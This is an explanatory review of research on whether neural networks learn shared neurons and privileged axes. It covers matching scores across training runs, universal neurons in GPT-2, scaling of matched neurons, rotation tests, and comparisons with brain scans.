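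### The first tests on image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an AlexNet-based network from different initial weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then correlated the units in one copy with those in the same layer of another, across all the validation images and, for convolutional layers, across positions within each image.

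In the first layer, correlations between neurons and their best matches ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, and the other convolutional layers showed a similar spread. Average correlations were highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. Li and colleagues concluded that networks reliably learn a core of shared features, along with rarer features that only some networks learn. Because correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, they repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much one neuron's activity reveals about another's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

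For many units, best match and one-to-one matching gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse, as with A2 in the example. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six units and another with five, one-to-one matching has to pair one of the six with an unrelated unit.

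They also tried to predict each unit from a small number of units in the other network. They concluded that small groups of units span the same low-dimensional spaces in different networks, but that the individual units within the groups differ. This is roughly what we would expect if training determined which information a group carries but left the axes within the group partly to chance.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines precisely what it means for groups of neurons to match. Each neuron is represented by the vector of its activations on all the test inputs. A set $X$ of neurons in one network matches a set $Y$ in the other if every neuron in $X$ is close to some weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$, and vice versa. "Close" means that the difference between the neuron's vector and the weighted sum is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of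 the length of the neuron's vector. A *simple match* is one that can't be broken down into smaller matches. If two networks had the same neurons in a different order, every simple match would consist of one neuron from each. The layers would match only as a large group if one were a rotation of the other that thoroughly mixed the neurons.

To find the largest match in a layer, one starts with all the layer's neurons in both networks and repeatedly removes any that the other network's remaining neurons can't reproduce, until there are none left to remove. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain.

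Wang and colleagues applied this method to VGG and ResNet convolutional classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the score was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and some layers near the output scored higher, but even there, hardly any simple matches were small, so single neurons almost never matched. Wang and colleagues say the scores near the output were high because two accurate networks must give similar answers.

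This result suggests much less similarity than the one from 2015, but the test is also much stricter. For a single pair of neurons, an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 requires a cosine of at least 0.95 between their activation vectors. A neuron that the other network reproduces to 85% of its squared activity fails, just like one that it can't reproduce at all. Each neuron that fails also can't be used to reproduce neurons in the other network, which can make more of them fail. Two networks can therefore be quite similar and still score near zero. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor way to measure similarity.

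### Wider networks and untrained networks

Perhaps these networks were too narrow. A layer with few neurons has to leave some features out, and different runs may leave out different ones. In an infinitely wide layer, the random initial weights would include every possible neuron in the same proportions in each run, so two runs should produce the same neurons.

Brown and colleagues tested whether practical networks approach this limit. They trained pairs of ResNet20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at increasing widths, up to 32 times the original width. The two networks in each pair had independent initial weights and data orders. The permutation-correlation hardly changed with width and stayed far below 1. Wider networks were easier to average together, but Brown and colleagues attribute this largely to other causes.

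Brown and colleagues then computed the same score for pairs of untrained networks. For all but the narrowest networks, the untrained pairs scored higher than the trained ones, so on average training made the best available match between the two sets of neurons worse. They take this as evidence against convergent learning, at least at the level of single neurons.

Neurons in two random networks can match closely even though neither network has learned anything. Suppose a layer's inputs vary along only two directions, with equal strength. Each random neuron then responds, before its nonlinearity, to some direction in a plane. With 100 neurons in each network, both sets of directions cover the whole circle fairly evenly, so most neurons in A have a counterpart in B that points almost the same way, and the average correlation between matched neurons is well above 0.9. Photographs vary in many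 more ways, but a few coarse properties such as overall brightness account for much of the variation, and untrained neurons will probably respond mostly to those. If training makes neurons respond to finer and more varied properties, the same number of neurons has to cover more directions, and the matches can get worse even if both networks learn useful things.

A moderately high permutation correlation after training isn't evidence that the networks learned the same neurons, because untrained networks also score high, and their score isn't a sign that they share meaningful units.

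The average also can't rule out that some neurons recur. If 5% of a layer's neurons matched with a correlation of 0.9 and the other 95% with 0.3, the permutation-correlation would be 0.33, only slightly higher than if every neuron matched with 0.3.

### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for a minority of neurons that recur across training runs. They took existing replications of GPT-2 in two sizes, with five random seeds per size, and recorded the activations of the MLP neurons on 100 million tokens of varied text. For each neuron in one model, they searched every layer of the other four models of the same size and found the most strongly correlated neuron in each.

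GPT2-medium has 98,304 MLP neurons, and with that many candidates, even a neuron without a true counterpart may have a best match that looks respectable. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues also mixed the activations of each layer in the other model with a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's *excess correlation* is

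$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \tilde{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the other four models, $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\tilde{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with the $j$-th mixture. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. This is demanding. A neuron with an average best match of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.25 passes, while one with 0.7 and 0.3 fails, although 0.7 is a strong correlation by most standards.

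In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, passed the 0.5 threshold. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled reason for choosing 0.5. But a neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them. In GPT2-medium, the gap between a neuron's best and worst result across the four models averaged 0.049, and 0.105 for universal neurons. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

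The universal neurons also have unusually large weights, and they are inactive most of the time but occasionally very active. The pre-activations of most other neurons are close to Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3, as one would expect if each neuron mixed many unrelated features.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to identify what the universal neurons respond to. They found that these neurons usually have a clear interpretation, and sorted them into families:

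- *Unigram neurons*, the most common type, respond to one particular word or part of a word. They are mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a universal neuron that responds most to the letter alone and somewhat less to tokens beginning with it.
- *Previous-token neurons* respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma.
- *Position neurons* respond to how far into the text a token is, regardless of which token it is.
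- *Syntax neurons* respond to grammatical features such as plurals, negation or verb forms.
- *Semantic neurons* respond to topics, for instance medical text or places in Canada.

Other neurons are easier to describe by their effects. Some late neurons raise the probability of a coherent group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common after the middle of the network, but neurons that lower them are more common at the very end. This pattern was very similar in all five seeds. The entropy neurons described earlier are also easier to describe by their effects, as are neurons that effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the start of the text.

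Many universal neurons have near duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Few of the duplicates had identical weights, so they may differ in the rarer things they respond to, or they may work as an ensemble whose errors partly cancel. One-to-one matching would work poorly for them because two runs may contain different numbers of duplicates.

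Gurnee and colleagues read this small share, 1 to 5%, as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. But a neuron for a single letter probably wouldn't appear in run after run if the axes were arbitrary. The two views are compatible, because the universal neurons could be exceptions in layers where most of the information isn't tied to particular neurons.

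### How the number of matches grows with size

The share of universal neurons was higher in GPT2-small than in GPT2-medium. Three models are too few to show whether the share falls as models grow, especially since Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT2-small and has a much lower share.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied a much wider range of models. Their language models come from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families and have between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. They ran two models of similar size from different families on the same set of about 10 million tokens and counted the mutual nearest neighbours, which they call Rosetta Neurons, among all the MLP neurons. For images, they compared models that generate pictures with models that analyse them.

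The models in each pair come from different families, so they differ in architecture and training data as well as seed. A neuron that recurs across such a pair is stronger evidence of generality than one that recurs between two seeds. But one can learn little from these counts about the effect of seed alone, and can't compare them directly with the 1 to 5% from GPT-2. The criterion also differs, since two neurons can be mutual nearest neighbours even if their correlation is modest.

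For each combination of families, the number of matches $R$ followed a power law,

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and images, and the fits were very close. The language models range from roughly 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, that increase multiplies the number of matches by about 10, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. The trend also held when Dravid and colleagues counted only neurons with matches in more than one other family.

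Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained models to test whether the number of matches grew only because larger models offer more candidates. They found few matches and no consistent trend. In the ResNet20 experiment, however, untrained networks mostly matched better than trained ones. Dravid and colleagues counted reciprocal pairs, whereas the ResNet20 experiment averaged over all neurons, and the two studies used very different networks. It is unclear which of these differences explains the discrepancy.

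As models grow, the matched neurons also become more selective. In the Pythia models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the unembedding vector of every token and calculated the excess kurtosis of the results, which is high if the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. Average excess kurtosis rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for unmatched ones. In the image models, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the neuron was responding to a single visual feature. The share of neurons judged to do so rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. Both measures are rough, and Dravid and colleagues recommend using them only to compare populations of neurons.

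A neuron in Pythia-6.9B that matches one in OPT responds selectively to JavaScript. When Dravid and colleagues used its activity to pick JavaScript functions out of a mixed collection of code, it achieved an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no errors. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The researchers chose this single example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how well a typical matched neuron would do.

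### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends, the shrinking share and the rising selectivity, with a model in which features compete for neurons. A network has more features than neurons, so it can't give every feature its own neuron. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each one helps reduce the loss, and assume that the importance of feature $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. The feature's *isolation*, $s_r$, is the strength of its signal relative to interference from other features, measured in the neuron that represents it most cleanly. Isolation is 0 if the feature is in superposition everywhere and large if it has a neuron almost to itself.

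The model assumes that training finds the isolation values that solve

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\;\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $w_r$ is the importance of feature $r$ and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm expresses diminishing returns: cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps a lot, while cleaning up a nearly pure one helps little. The total amount of isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The solution follows in a few steps.

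1. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. Its value is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, so $1+s_r$ must be proportional to the feature's importance.
2. Let $r_0$ be the rank at which isolation runs out. Then $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ for features up to that rank, and $s_r = 0$ for all the rest.
3. Added up over all features, this comes to an amount roughly proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$. Since the budget is proportional to $N$, the cutoff $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$.
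4. Two models will contain matching neurons for a feature only if its isolation exceeds some threshold $\tau$. Otherwise the interference, which differs from model to model, hides the match. The number of features above the threshold is $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, which also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, the number of matches grows more slowly than the network. For example, let $\beta$ be 2 and $\tau$ be 3. If the cutoff is at rank 10, the five most important features produce matches, and the isolation of the top feature is 99. Moving the cutoff to rank 20 takes about 4.5 times as many neurons. Ten features then produce matches, so the number of matches per neuron falls by more than half. The isolation of the top feature, however, rises to 399.

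This also fits the definition of a feature in *Toy Models* as something to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. In the capacity model, every feature eventually gets its own neuron as networks grow, but the share of neurons dedicated to a single feature keeps falling because larger networks also represent more features.

The model doesn't predict the exponent, though, because Dravid and colleagues assume the importance curve rather than measure it. An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 implies a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. They also assume that models from different families rank features the same way, and they leave it to future work to derive the result from how networks actually train. The rise in selectivity is better evidence for the model. If larger models had less in common, perhaps because their developers made different choices, the share of matches would also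 fall, but there would be no obvious reason for the remaining matches to become cleaner.

### Whether recurring parts matter more

If the neurons that recur carry the most important features, removing them should do more damage than removing others. Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained 18 LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, to translate English into one of five languages or to copy it. They trained three models for each target on different sentences, so any two models differed in their data and often in their task.

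They ranked the 500 neurons in the top layer of each model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, by their strongest correlation with any neuron in any other model. They ignored the sign of the correlation, which makes sense for an LSTM because its neurons can carry the same information with the sign flipped. For example, one neuron in an English–Arabic model responded to verb tense, and its best counterparts had a correlation of 0.66 in another Arabic model and −0.69 in a French one.

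In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the 50 top-ranked neurons lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence.

Anthony Bau and colleagues also ranked directions that mix many neurons by how strongly two models share them. Erasing just the top five directions lowered the BLEU score by 15 points. Shared information therefore seems to matter a great deal, but this experiment is no evidence that it has to be in single neurons. The researchers didn't match neurons or directions for variance, so some of the differences in damage may just reflect how much activity each removal erased.

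Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ran a similar test on five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training. At the excess-correlation threshold of 0.5, 4.74% of the neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the universal neurons stayed universal from one point to the next, and more than 90% did in the last two layers. Neurons in the lower-middle layers changed status most often.

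Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing non-universal neurons changed them very little. Nandan and colleagues describe the second group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total. GPT-2 seems unlikely to predict text almost as well without them, so the control group may have been smaller than described. The effect was also by far the largest in the first layer, where many neurons respond to single words and every later layer depends on them. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, so zeroing one probably changes the residual stream more than zeroing an average neuron does. The result fits the idea that recurring neurons matter more, but controls matched for layer, number and size of effect on the residual stream would make it more convincing.

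Work on attention heads points the other way. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in 26 configurations, most of them from 50 seeds. A head's attention pattern is a table of how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, so researchers can compare it directly between models. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs and averaged the similarities to get a *stability* score. In one eight-layer model, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Adding weight decay made heads more stable, especially in deeper models, and hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

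Bali and colleagues then zeroed each head in turn and measured the rise in perplexity. They report that, in deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important. The evidence is weak because each layer has only 8 to 16 heads, the perplexity comes from 100 short prompts, and they describe the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy. The plain-language summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 limits the claim to some of the deeper layers.

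The stability of attention heads has no direct bearing on whether neuron axes are special, because heads aren't neurons and rotating the residual stream leaves their attention patterns unchanged. Redundancy may explain the apparent conflict with the neuron results. A head with several near copies in its own layer will be easier to match in another run than a head unlike any other in its layer, and removing it alone will do less damage because the copies remain. Consistent with this, Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were the least stable and the least similar to other heads in their layer. Universal neurons often have near duplicates too, but the neuron studies removed them in large groups, so fewer copies remained to compensate.

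## Comparing native axes with rotated ones

Rotating a layer's axes gives a baseline for judging a matching score. Researchers run a trained network on many inputs, record a layer's activations, rotate the recorded vectors and compute the score again, all without changing the network. The same comparison works for any measure that examines axes one at a time, such as the number of axes that respond to something a person can name.

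Let $f(x)$ be a layer's activation vector for input $x$, and let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so the rotated activations are $Qf(x)$. A rotation preserves distances and loses no information, so if the score falls after rotation, the change of axes must be the cause.

The axes can also be rotated partway. Any rotation of a high-dimensional space consists of turns in separate planes, each by its own angle. The rotation $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane by a fraction $\alpha$ of the angle that $Q$ turns it. If $Q$ turns a plane by 60 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ turns it by 30. At $\alpha = 0$ the axes are the native ones, and at $\alpha = 1$ they are fully random. The score should fall as $\alpha$ grows if the native axes are special, and stay flat if they are arbitrary.

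### Are neurons easier to interpret than random directions?

In an early comparison, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found random directions about as meaningful as single units. Using a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, they collected the held-out images that most activated a single unit and those with the largest $v \cdot f(x)$ for a random direction $v$, then compared them by eye. In the digit network, for example, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal straight stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole and not in single units.

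Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took this conclusion as their default hypothesis and tested it with an automatic measure. They assembled a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The measure works like this for each unit of a convolutional layer:

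1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark every place above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled. This ratio is the *intersection over union*, or IoU.
4. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

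A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector. The cutoff for a detector is lenient. If the marked area and the area labelled "lamp" are equally large, an overlap of about 8% is enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector.

The rotation test used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classified places. A random rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. Bau and colleagues also asked people to check labels for the units in this layer that human raters had found interpretable. The checkers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written.

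The two papers measured different things, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Almost any direction can seem meaningful if you look only at the few images that score highest along it. Suppose a layer places images of the digit 2 near the point (10, 0) and images of the digit 5 near (0, 10). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the 2s score about 6 and the 5s about 8. The top ten images will probably all be 5s, so the direction will seem to detect 5s. But it's a poor detector, because the 2s score nearly as high. The IoU is computed over the whole image collection, so it is lower when an axis responds where the concept is absent or fails to respond where it is present.

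The layer's score counts different concepts, so it could fall sharply if most of the rotated axes responded to the same few prominent ones, even if each axis looked meaningful on its own. The 80% fall in the score therefore does not necessarily mean that the number of interpretable axes fell by 80%.

*Network Dissection* provides better evidence because it fixes the criterion in advance and counts the results, while Szegedy and colleagues show a handful of examples. Some of their descriptions, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", could also fit many images. Still, the rotation test in *Network Dissection* covers only one layer of one network and can detect only the concepts on its list. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes only that units are significantly more interpretable than expected of an arbitrary basis.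 The rotation test by Godfrey and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion in another image classifier.

The older result is still useful because it shows that a random direction can have top images that look alike. Similar top images are therefore not enough to show that a neuron is special.

### Comparing layers of different widths

The same design can test whether two networks share the same axes, without a list of concepts. One-to-one matching requires layers with equal numbers of neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removes this restriction by letting a neuron match partly to one neuron and partly to another.

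They explain the idea with warehouses. Each neuron in network A is a warehouse with goods to send, and each neuron in network B is a warehouse that needs goods. The total amount is 1. A's $n_A$ neurons each send $1/n_A$, and B's $n_B$ neurons each receive $1/n_B$. Let $x_i$ be the list of neuron $i$'s activations on all inputs, let $y_j$ be the same for neuron $j$ in B, and let $P_{ij}$ be the amount that $i$ sends to $j$. Sending goods costs more if the two neurons respond differently, and the *soft-matching distance* comes from the cheapest plan:

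$$d = \sqrt{\min_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert^2}.$$

The matching plan also gives a correlation score, provided that each neuron's activations have a mean of zero and the same overall size:

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}.$$

If the layers have the same width, $s$ is the permutation-correlation. For layers of different widths, suppose A has two neurons and B has three, with these correlations:

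| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each neuron in A has 1/2 to send, and each neuron in B must receive 1/3. The best plan sends 1/3 from A1 to B1 and 1/3 from A2 to B3. The remaining 1/6 from each neuron in A goes to B2. The score is $\tfrac13(0.9) + \tfrac13(0.9) + \tfrac16(0.6) + \tfrac16(0.3) = 0.75$.

Best match can also handle unequal widths, but it can make a wide layer look similar to networks that have nothing in common. Khosla and Williams imagine two such networks with three neurons each, and a third network that contains copies of all six neurons. Best match gives each small network a perfect score of 1 with the large one. Soft matching gives 0.5, because each small network matches only half of the large network's neurons.

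Khosla and Williams applied the score to early and late layers of convolutional image classifiers. They compared ResNet20 networks that differed only in their seed, and ResNet20 with VGG16, a different architecture. They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Agreement was always highest on the native axes and decreased as one network's axes were rotated further from them. They conclude that networks converge on similar, though not identical, axes.

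However, part of this decrease could have a simpler cause than similar tuning. Suppose the two networks share only a slight tendency for every neuron to respond more strongly to high-contrast images, which gives any neuron in A a correlation of 0.3 with any neuron in B. Every possible pairing of native axes then scores 0.3, even though no neuron in A has a particular partner in B. After a random rotation, about half of A's new axes respond less strongly to high-contrast images, and the score drops to about zero. Running the same test on untrained networks would help rule out this explanation, because they could share such a signal without having learned anything.

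### Vision, hearing and the brain

Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. The scans used functional MRI, which estimates activity in each *voxel*, a small cube of tissue, from changes in blood flow. Predicting each voxel from a freely weighted mixture of all the units in a network showed little difference between the models or between three visual pathways in the brain. Under soft matching, however, the convolutional networks fitted the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than the transformers did, and all four models fitted it better than the other two pathways.

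Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the rotation test to hearing in a larger study, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They report that axes are consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and de Varda and colleagues cite it as published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Yamins and Nayebi treat it as one of the findings a theory of convergent axes needs to explain.

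Agreement between brains and networks is interesting because they differ in so many other ways. But a voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so its tuning depends both on what each neuron does and on how the brain groups similar neurons. The brain-scan results therefore apply to the axes of small patches of tissue and don't show that single biological neurons match single artificial ones.

Khosla and colleagues also report that native axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than rotated ones, and that they generalise better under biologically realistic constraints. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues followed up in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) by testing whether the right axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that either rewarded or penalised soft-matching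 agreement with one layer of a reference network. For every layer, the networks rewarded for agreement were more accurate than those penalised for it, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because a network can reduce its soft-matching score either by rotating its axes or by representing different information. The penalised networks may have done worse because they had to avoid useful information that the reference network had learned. Comparing the scores with those from a measure that ignores rotations would help separate the two explanations.

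Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, found that networks sometimes have special axes even where there is no nonlinearity, though the effect should disappear there if nonlinearities cause it. They predicted one person's brain scans from a model's units, ranked the units by their weight in the prediction, and repeated the prediction with only the top few percent. They then did the same with randomly rotated axes. If the useful information is concentrated in a few native units, those units should predict the scans better than an equally small selection of rotated axes.

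In some vision transformers, the choice of axes mattered even at layer outputs where no elementwise nonlinearity acts. A few native units in these models were as useful as the same number of *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most. With the same architecture, the effect was stronger after training on captioned or unlabelled images than after ordinary training on labelled images. Robinson and Bonner suggest that optimisers that treat each weight separately, such as Adam, may be responsible.

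### Residual coordinates in language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the most thorough rotation test on language models. They studied residual coordinates rather than MLP neurons, so Yamins and Nayebi's theorem gives no reason to expect these axes to recur.

The 12 models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters and come from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba. Mamba models process text by updating a running state instead of using attention, so they aren't transformers. To compare the models, de Varda and colleagues ran each one on 627 sentences and averaged its activations over the words of each sentence.

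For each coordinate of the target model, they used 60% of the sentences to find the axis of the other model that had the strongest correlation with it, positive or negative. They then measured each pair's correlation on a separate 20%, because the best of several hundred candidates will often correlate well by luck. A wide layer still has an advantage under this matching, but rotation doesn't change a layer's width, so that advantage can't explain a difference between native and rotated axes.

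Large outliers could distort the comparison, though. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a variance of 400 and the others have a variance of 1. After a random rotation, the outlier contributes about a third of the variance of a typical axis. The rotated axes would then look much alike, and the native ones might do better only because the outlier is confined to one of them. De Varda and colleagues standardised each coordinate's activations and excluded the first token of each sentence, final punctuation and special tokens. In most of the models, these tokens had far larger activations than the others and had inflated the results. Both precautions should reduce the problem.

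With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. It was positive in all 12 comparisons and nearly the same at four depths. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.30, when the other model was a Pythia-160M trained from a different seed, but rotation reduced it by about the same amount as for the other pairs. So whatever the models' axes have in common isn't limited to one architecture.

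#### Brain responses and linguistic features

De Varda and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, in two experiments. They used the voxels in language-responsive areas that gave the most consistent responses. The best-matched native coordinate had an average correlation with a voxel of 0.065 in one experiment and 0.071 in the other. Rotation reduced these figures to 0.054 and 0.052. The decreases were small in absolute terms, but they amounted to 17% and 27% of the original scores and occurred in all 12 models.

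Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. With most people reading each sentence in three sessions, the reported consistency of the voxels implies a ceiling of roughly 0.5. The actual scores are far below that, so they are low partly because a single residual coordinate is a poor predictor of a voxel.

When matched pairs had to be positively correlated, the native advantage in the second brain experiment became marginal, but the other conclusions held. De Varda and colleagues attribute this change to GPT-2 XL, where all coordinates in the later layers share a signal with the same sign. Rotated axes carry that signal with either sign, so they can match more voxels.

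The third set of targets were linguistic features. Some tests checked whether a coordinate could distinguish correct from incorrect endings of invented words, grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, or "caterpillars, and other insects" from "caterpillars, and other gems". Others used people's ratings of 13,372 words, either for how strongly they perceive the thing named through each of six senses or for its emotional qualities. The table also gives the correlation after the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find for each target.

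| Feature | Native minus random | Models with a native advantage | Score after best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

To find the best rotation, the researchers started from the native axes and adjusted them step by step to raise the matching score. They then tested the result on data not used in the search. The best rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target, usually by much more than the native axes beat the random ones. A single rotation also worked for all the linguistic features at once with hardly any loss. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes "partially canonical".

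The high scores for linguistic features are less surprising given that these tests involve only 23 quantities, while even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 residual coordinates. A rotation can point 23 axes in almost any directions that are close to perpendicular, and the other 745 don't have to match anything. The scores show that these features lie along readable directions, most of which aren't native axes, but not that some other complete set of axes would be better for everything the model represents. The comparison between models is a harder test because one rotation has to produce good matches for hundreds of coordinates, and the best rotation still did clearly better than the native axes.

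#### Readouts and training

The native axes also allowed sparser readouts. De Varda and colleagues trained a linear predictor for each feature and measured the kurtosis of its weights across coordinates. A high value means the predictor relies mainly on a few coordinates. In every model, the kurtosis was higher on the native axes than on rotated ones. They suggest that sparser readouts could reduce interference between different kinds of information, but they didn't test this. Also, the researchers fitted the readouts themselves, so the results aren't direct evidence of how the model's later layers use the coordinates.

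To find out when the advantage appears, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the native advantage averaged 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end, it had increased in all five sizes and averaged 0.014. Most of the increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens. Most of the advantage is therefore learned, and the architecture alone contributes little or nothing.

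Adam is one possible cause here too. De Varda and colleagues suggest that if a residual coordinate gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it may inherit their tuning. Those neurons can recur across models, so the residual coordinates could recur too. One could test this by checking whether the best-matched coordinates receive input from the best-matched MLP neurons.

In vision networks and sensory areas of the brain, the native axes come much closer to the best rotation than they do here. De Varda and colleagues wonder whether language differs from vision because a language model has to use the same activations for grammar, meaning and reasoning. But the cause could also be that residual coordinates, unlike most units of a convolutional network, don't pass through a nonlinearity. Repeating the test on MLP neurons in the same language models would show how much of the difference comes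 from language.

### Low agreement can still be above chance

Brown and colleagues cast doubt on shared axes, while Khosla and Williams found evidence for them, even though both studied ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their results are compatible because Brown and colleagues compared the matching score of trained networks with the scores for a perfect match and for untrained networks, while Khosla and Williams compared the score for native axes with the score for rotated ones.

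Suppose two trained networks have a permutation-correlation of 0.4, which falls to 0.2 when one network's axes are rotated, and two untrained networks score 0.5. The trained networks' native axes agree more than chance would predict, because rotation lowers the score. But 0.4 is still far from 1, so most neurons lack a close partner. Training has also made the neurons harder to match overall, since the untrained networks score higher.

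The comparison with untrained networks is misleading if they would also score highly on rotated axes. For instance, if the untrained pair scored 0.5 on its native axes and 0.48 after rotation, the score would come mostly from the simple structure of the activations, not from shared neurons. Whether the gap between native and rotated axes grows during training is therefore more informative. In all but the smallest of the Pythia models, agreement peaked early in training, then dropped and only partly recovered, but the gap slowly grew. Neither ResNet20 study reports the gap for untrained networks.

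For language models, the gap is very small. A correlation of 0.27 means that one coordinate accounts for about 7% of its partner's variance, and a correlation of 0.25 means about 6%. On average, studying a residual coordinate will teach a researcher only slightly more about other models than studying a random direction.

The effect is so consistent that it is hard to dismiss as an accident. If rotation made no difference, all 12 comparisons between models would point the same way only about once in 2,000 attempts. The real probability is higher, because every comparison includes the same Pythia model and so they aren't independent. But the brain scans, linguistic features and training runs also show a gap in the same direction, and we would expect no gap if residual axes were completely arbitrary.

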